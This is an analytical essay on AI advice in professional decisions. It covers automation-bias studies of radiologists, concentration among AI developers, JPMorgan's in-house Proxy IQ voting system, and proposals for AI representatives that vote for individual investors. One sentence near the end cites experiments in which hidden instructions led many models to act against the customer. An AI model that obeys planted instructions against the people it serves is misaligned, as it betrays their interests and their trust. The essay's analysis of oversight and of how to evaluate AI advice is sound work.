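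Professions can impose duties without a new law. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers must check AI output, and that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. This duty suits invented cases well, because a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute. Even so, by the end of 2025 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases involving material invented by AI. The risk of punishment hasn't been enough to make everyone check, though the database doesn't measure how many lawyers checked properly.

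Most verdicts are harder to check than a citation. A doctor can't look up whether a faint shadow is cancer, and a fund manager can't look up whether a merger will succeed. The person responsible has to form a separate judgement, which the AI's answer may already have influenced.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

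| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists too trusting. A real AI that is nearly always right would give them even more reason to trust it.

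Reviewers can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. If an AI is wrong in a share e of cases, reviewers correct a share c of its mistakes and spoil a share s of its correct answers, review reduces the total number of errors only if

c × e > s × (1 − e)

Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and its reviewers perform like the most experienced group in the table. They correct about 23 of the 50 mistakes but wrongly change about 168 of the 950 correct answers, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 195. They would reduce the number of errors only if they wrongly changed fewer than 2.4% of the correct answers. The increase in errors exaggerates the harm, because neighbouring categories are similar and many of the wrong changes would make little difference to the patient. But the example explains why people with a duty to review an AI's answers find it harder to improve on them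 as the AI gets better.

Asking the AI for its reasons may not help much. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and by 9.1 points when the model also showed which parts of an X-ray it had relied on. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. A language model can give fuller reasons than a marked X-ray, so the result may not apply to current chatbots.

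*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments predate today's models, which are better than most people at many more tasks. Human review therefore seems most useful where the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a patient said in the consulting room or what a fund's clients want.

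For other cases, organisations can change the order of the work. A radiologist could record a finding before seeing the AI's, and a second reader could examine only the cases where the two disagree. Unlike a signature at the end, this preserves an independent opinion. It is also slower or more expensive than approving the AI's answer, and unless a regulator accepts that, the duty will mainly determine whom to blame instead of producing real oversight.

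### Concentration among AI developers

The market for AI models is also concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through developer interfaces. The figure is a year old and leaves out people who use chatbots directly, but it is close to the combined share of ISS and Glass Lewis.

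More competition between developers would limit any one developer's power to raise prices or favour its sponsors. It would do less to reduce shared mistakes, because models from rival companies often give the same wrong answers. Products with different brands may also run on the same model, including a hospital's diagnostic assistant and the service it uses for second opinions, so buyers should at least be able to find out which model each product uses.

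The antitrust case against RealPage is more relevant to AI than the idea of treating ISS's clients as a group. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who may reject the recommendations. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential rent data, which its software used to help them avoid competing. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to limit its use of such data, without admitting wrongdoing.

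The government sued even though the recommendations were not binding. But the landlords were competitors who had supplied the data behind one another's recommendations, whereas ISS's clients mostly receive advice based on public documents and don't compete over how they vote. Two voters who ask the same chatbot about a candidate have even less in common with the landlords. Antitrust law is therefore most likely to apply to AI advice when competing businesses use one system to set prices or wages, especially if they give it their private data.

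## AI systems that take over the proxy advisor's work

JPMorgan now uses AI for part of the work it once paid proxy advisors to do. In January 2026 its asset management arm told staff it would stop using the advisors for votes at US companies and rely on an internal system called Proxy IQ. Reuters' *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026) reports that the bank described this as an industry first.

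The change affects less than the often-quoted $7 trillion in client assets, which covers the bank's whole asset and wealth management business. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) gives the asset management arm's total as $4.3 trillion at the end of 2025. About $1.3 trillion of that was in equities, and bonds and cash carry no votes at shareholder meetings.

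### What Proxy IQ does

JPMorgan moved away from proxy advisors in stages. In the 2025 voting season, its fund managers and its stewardship specialists, who handle voting and talks with companies, stopped seeing outside recommendations. That year the firm also began building its own research on more than 3,000 US annual meetings, using AI to assess filings, collect data and summarise research. Since 1 April 2026, early in the busy season, it has used no outside proxy research or data in the US, except when it delegates a vote because of a conflict of interest or a legal requirement.

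It is less clear how far the AI goes beyond research. The internal memo, quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, describes a tool that "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data". According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (2026), Proxy IQ also manages votes and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. Those recommendations would be AI verdicts, while the summaries are closer to ISS's research reports.

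People still make the decisions, under rules set out in J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026). Some guidelines prescribe a vote, which staff can override if they record their reasons. Others, including those on executive pay, mergers and contested elections, call for case-by-case judgement. The proxy administrator decides whether to refer these votes to the portfolio managers. Each team may vote its own clients' shares differently, and in 2025 JPMorgan split its votes on 2,198 of 100,672 proposals, or about 2%.

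The firm has 31 stewardship specialists and voted at 10,182 meetings in 2025, about 330 per specialist. More than 1,000 investment professionals can help, but voting is only a small part of their work. Many of these people will probably read the AI's summary but not the company's proxy statement, so a mistake in the summary could change a vote even though a person formally makes the decision.

Outsiders can read JPMorgan's guidelines and its reasons for selected votes. In a 2025 contest at the energy company Phillips 66, it supported two of an activist's four nominees because they had relevant industry experience. Outsiders can learn much less about the AI. The guidelines describe the voting process without mentioning it, and the stewardship report's short account of the new US research gives neither the model's name nor an error rate. JPMorgan's policy is to keep documents "created by JPMAM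 personnel" that were material to a voting decision. It is unclear whether that covers a summary written by software. Such a summary would be important evidence if the firm later had to explain a mistaken vote.

### What JPMorgan still delegates

JPMorgan told staff in the memo that it was the first major investment firm to "fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" in US voting. But under the guidelines it published three months later, outside voting services still administer its instructions for every company. They may also decide the vote when only certain index-tracking portfolios hold the shares, or when JPMorgan has a conflict of interest. The voting statistics in its stewardship report also come from a proxy advisor.

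The exception for conflicts exists because JPMorgan is also an investment bank. If its bankers advise a company on a merger, its fund managers may have to vote on the same deal. An AI system that belongs to JPMorgan can't provide the independence the SEC wanted in 2003, when it suggested using outside advice, so JPMorgan can send the vote to an independent third party. But its fund managers can ask permission to vote against the proposal themselves, presumably because opposing a deal the bank worked on is unlikely to look like a favour to the bank.

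Votes at rival firms raise a similar question. In 2025 JPMorgan voted against executive pay at Citigroup and split its votes on pay at Goldman Sachs. The guidelines' examples of material conflicts don't include votes at competing banks, although the list is not exhaustive.

Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has called the proxy advisors "incompetent". Dimon is not a neutral critic, since the advisors also judge his own company's pay and directors. Torrenzano also warns that JPMorgan may be making itself a new gatekeeper. This warning would be more convincing if JPMorgan sold its Proxy IQ system to other fund managers. JPMorgan uses the system to vote its own clients' shares, whereas ISS advises thousands of investors.

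### The voting record and Wells Fargo

Worldwide, JPMorgan opposed management on 10.5% of proposals in 2025, and on 15% of those about executive pay. These figures are a poor baseline for Proxy IQ, which covers only US companies. The annual voting records of JPMorgan's US mutual funds are more useful because they list each vote.

Researchers could use these records to separate the influence of a proxy advisor's recommendation from that of its report. JPMorgan's staff stopped seeing recommendations in the 2025 season and stopped using the outside research in 2026. If JPMorgan's votes moved away from those of similar managers in 2025, the recommendations had probably influenced its votes. A further move in 2026 would suggest that the outside research had influenced them too, or that the AI research was changing them.

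The comparison should use other very large managers. The research firm Morningstar found that the ten largest US managers, including JPMorgan, already voted very differently from the next 40 on shareholder proposals between 2023 and 2025. JPMorgan was therefore not a typical follower of proxy advice, and its departure from that advice may change few results.

Wells Fargo's wealth and investment management arm, with about $2.5 trillion in client assets, announced a similar move later in January, according to Ballotpedia. It left ISS for an internal voting platform that runs on Broadridge technology (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*, 2026). Voting in-house can therefore still depend on an outside supplier, and it doesn't necessarily involve AI.

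### The case for AI agents

On 8 January 2026, the day after Reuters reported the JPMorgan memo, Brian Daly ended his SEC speech with what he called "a plug for artificial intelligence". He expected that an AI agent would soon be able to read hundreds of proxy statements, assess them against an investment adviser's values and recommend votes "pretty much, for free".

Daly said that people would have to train the agents and review their output, and that AI should support human judgement instead of replacing it. Advisers would also have to consider transparency, their fiduciary duties and whether the process could be audited. He was speaking for himself and not for the Commission, so the speech gives advisers no formal legal protection. But investment advisers once stretched two staff letters into a general excuse for following ISS, and some may find this speech reassuring too.

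The main expense is the staff time needed to review the AI's recommendations. Checking 28,000 of them, roughly a year's ballot items for the Russell 3000, would take over 2,300 hours at five minutes each, which is more than one person's working year. If staff spent half an hour on each of the 5% or so that are contested and skipped the rest, they would need about 700 hours. A medium-sized firm could manage that, but a contested director election that the AI wrongly classed as routine would get no review.

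Daly's criticisms of proxy advice also apply to AI agents. He asked whether clients benefit from an investment adviser's expertise if the adviser's votes on non-routine matters nearly always match a proxy advisor's standard policy. The same question applies to an adviser whose votes nearly always match a model's output. The argument that investors who follow one proxy advisor could form a "group" is weak, but it would apply equally to managers who habitually follow the same AI model.

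Daly also asked why an adviser votes at all if voting is so burdensome that the adviser needs extensive outside help. Cheap AI removes the burden, but it doesn't give an uninterested adviser a reason to vote. A computer-driven fund with no view on directors could use it to vote in every election at almost no cost, although Daly cited such funds as an example of when not voting makes sense.

### Glass Lewis without a benchmark policy

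Corporate Board Member's *Proxy Advisors Under Renewed Scrutiny* describes ISS and Glass Lewis as moving from a single standard recommendation towards research and analysis that clients can customise. Glass Lewis is going further and will end its benchmark policy in 2027. Newspapers will then find it harder to report that Glass Lewis "backs" or "opposes" a pay plan, because its recommendation will depend on the client.

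Without a Glass Lewis benchmark, votes should become more varied if clients choose policies that reflect their own views. Companies would also have less reason to design executive pay around one firm's rules. In Malenko and colleagues' model, an advisor slants its public recommendation to create close votes and sell more reports, which it couldn't do without a public recommendation. But small investors who don't pay for advice would lose a free source of information. If most clients chose the same ready-made policy, that policy would in effect become a new benchmark.

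The company's merger with Clarity AI closed on 23 September 2026. Clarity AI, founded in 2017, sells sustainability data and AI analytics to financial institutions. Dina reports that the combined firm has more than 900 staff and will base its sustainability, data and AI work in Madrid. The firm plans to link investment analysis, sustainability data, engagement with companies and voting on one platform. Investors now often use separate systems for these tasks.

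Using one platform for both investing and voting would make it easier for a fund to vote consistently with its reasons for buying a share, but some mistakes would then affect both decisions. If the platform overstated a company's emissions, the fund might sell some of its shares and vote the rest against the directors because of the same wrong number. With separate data suppliers, the fund would have a better chance of noticing the discrepancy.

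### AI representatives for individual investors

With in-house AI, the fund manager still controls how the fund votes. Pass-through voting gives savers a say, but few use it, and those who do have to choose a whole voting policy from a list. A saver who supports most climate proposals but not those aimed at their own industry may find no policy that matches their views.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative. Investors would answer questions about their views, some in their own words, and update the answers over time. A language model would then predict how each investor would vote on a proposal. It could use the answers alone, or the fund could train it further on the investor's past choices. Extra training may improve accuracy, but a model trained only on environmental votes might do badly on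 mergers.

The fund would weight each prediction by the money invested. If investor i has put in sᵢ, that investor's weight is

vᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

and the fund's predicted support for the proposal is

v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ

where πᵢ is the predicted probability that investor i would vote for it. Suppose a fund has three investors.

| Investor | Amount invested | Weight | Probability of support | Contribution |
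|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 0.5 | 55% | 27.5% |
| B | $30,000 | 0.3 | 60% | 18.0% |
| C | $20,000 | 0.2 | 10% | 2.0% |
| Total | $100,000 | 1.0 | – | 47.5% |

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether the fund keeps the probabilities or rounds each one to a yes or a no, and whether it splits its votes in proportion or casts them all with the majority. These choices matter a great deal if the fund holds 1,000 shares.

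| | Probabilities kept | Probabilities rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Votes split in proportion | 475 for, 525 against | 800 for, 200 against |
| All votes with the majority | 1,000 against | 1,000 for |

The same predictions can therefore produce opposite results. Rounding treats A's 55% as firm support, although 55% is close to even odds. Keeping the probabilities and splitting the votes seems safest, because a small prediction error then has only a small effect.

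Fulay and colleagues worry that predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Random errors largely cancel out across thousands of investors, but consistent errors about one group skew the total. If a group holds 20% of a fund's money and the model predicts 50% support among its members when the true figure is 70%, the estimate of support across the whole fund will be four percentage points too low. Fulay and colleagues cite research in which long interviews with individuals reduced this kind of bias, but few savers will sit through a long interview about shareholder voting.

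They also fear that investors may become even less attentive once an AI votes for them, and gradually lose the ability to judge its choices. They therefore want each AI representative to tell its investor about every vote, explain its reasons and accept corrections. They argue that shareholder voting is a relatively safe place to try such representatives because most small investors hardly take part now, so a representative could increase their influence.

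The proposal also suggests that the representative might eventually predict how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge, which is harder to defend. A fund can check predictions of actual votes by asking investors, but it can't easily check what they would want if they were better informed. A developer could therefore present its own opinion as the investor's considered view. Fulay and colleagues accept that avoiding this is a key challenge, but they also call AI representatives "incorruptible". That claim is difficult to accept given the sponsored-flight experiments, in which hidden instructions led many models to act against the customer.

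The proposal has not been accompanied by an experiment, but Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study a simple version mathematically. Two people each tell an AI representative something about their preferences, and the group decision is the average of what the representatives express. On average, a representative expresses

λθ + (1 − λ)μ

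Here θ is the person's true preference, μ is the AI's starting assumption about people in general, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. If an investor's true support for a proposal is 0.9, the AI's starting assumption is 0.5, and λ is 0.25, the representative will express support of 0.6.

People reveal less about their preferences when doing so takes effort. In the model, two people with similar preferences rely on each other to supply the information, while two who disagree reveal more to stop the decision moving away from what they want. AI representatives never serve the two people's combined preferences better than direct participation would, but they can still be worthwhile once the effort they save is counted. Most savers don't vote at all, so direct participation is an unrealistic comparison for them. The greater concern is that if a million savers each reveal very little,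 the AI would in effect cast a million votes based on its own starting assumption.

### Comparing language models with ISS

Direct tests of AI voting advice can mislead. Kekst CNC's comparison of four chatbots with ISS and Glass Lewis covered only selected contests for board seats, so it is weak evidence of how chatbots would handle the thousands of pay votes and ordinary board elections that make up most of a proxy advisor's work.

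For those votes, the rate of agreement with ISS is a poor measure. In Malenko and Shen's sample, ISS supported 1,764 of 2,020 pay proposals, so a program that approved every proposal without reading it would have agreed with ISS 87% of the time. A model that opposed 256 proposals, only half of which ISS also opposed, would have the same agreement rate. A useful test would measure agreement separately for the proposals ISS supported and those it opposed.

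The researchers would also have to use meetings held after the model's training ended and block its access to the news, or the model could repeat a recommendation it had read. Even then, agreement with ISS would not show that the model was right, because nobody knows how accurate ISS is. Checking the facts behind each recommendation, such as directors' attendance and the size of bonuses, would be more informative. Giving the same ballot to several models would show how often they made the same mistake.

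### Many firms, few models

Some lawyers expect in-house systems to make voting less uniform. Rourke Reed, in *JPMorgan’s Split With Proxy Advisers*, predicts that votes will vary more if other managers follow JPMorgan. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) similarly treats the bank's exit as a break in the consensus around ISS and Glass Lewis.

Having managers write their own voting guidelines seems to work better for disagreements about policy than for mistakes of fact. Suppose ten managers have their own guidelines but use the same language model to read companies' filings. One company's pay plan gives the chief executive a full bonus on resigning, and the model wrongly concludes that the bonus is payable only after a dismissal. If four of the managers have a rule against paying executives who resign, all four will miss the problem, while the other six would have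 voted the same way regardless. A similar mistake by ISS could mislead every investor who relied on its report, so separate guidelines limit the damage. Separate models would limit it further only if they read the filing differently, and models from rival developers often make the same errors.

Votes are also likely to diversify most among the largest managers, who often disagreed with ISS before they had AI and can afford their own data, guidelines and reviewers. Small managers follow proxy advisors most closely. If they switch to a general chatbot with a few lines of instructions, they may replace one shared source with another that they understand less well, because ISS publishes its benchmark guidelines, while a chatbot fills the gaps in vague instructions with its own assumptions.

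JPMorgan's system is therefore weak evidence of how AI will affect the rest of the market. Fund managers could make the risk easier to judge by disclosing which model and main data suppliers they use. Without that information, fifty managers' votes may look like fifty separate judgements when most depend on two or three models.

### Scrutiny of private advice

A switch from ISS to an in-house system also changes what companies and the public can see.

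| | ISS's benchmark advice | JPMorgan's in-house system |
|---|---|---|
| Voting guidelines | Public | Public |
| Research on each company | Subscribers | JPMorgan's staff |
| Recommendation before the meeting | Clients, and often the press | JPMorgan's staff |
| Votes after the meeting | Public for US mutual funds | Public for US mutual funds |

The main loss is in the third row. When ISS opposed the golden parachute at Warner Bros., the company had two weeks to answer, and other shareholders could weigh the argument. If JPMorgan's AI misreads a pay plan, the company may learn of JPMorgan's opposition only when it sees the votes, and even then it won't know whether the opposition came from an error or a considered judgement. Mistakes also take more work to correct. ISS can send a corrected report to all its clients, but a company facing fifty in-house systems would have to contact fifty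 managers, most of whom probably made no mistake.

Researchers would also find it harder to measure an in-house system's influence. Malenko and Shen could measure ISS's influence because ISS applied a known cutoff and its recommendations were available for thousands of companies. An in-house system may have no fixed cutoff, and its developer may change the underlying model mid-season. The manager could rerun old ballots on the new version to see which recommendations change, but outsiders couldn't.

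Privacy has some advantages. Shareholders can't copy a recommendation they never see, and companies can't tailor their pay plans to a system whose workings they don't know. A few days before voting, a manager could send each company only the facts that the manager's AI had extracted, much as Glass Lewis lets companies check its data. The company could then correct a wrong bonus figure without learning how the manager intended to vote, which would preserve most of these advantages.
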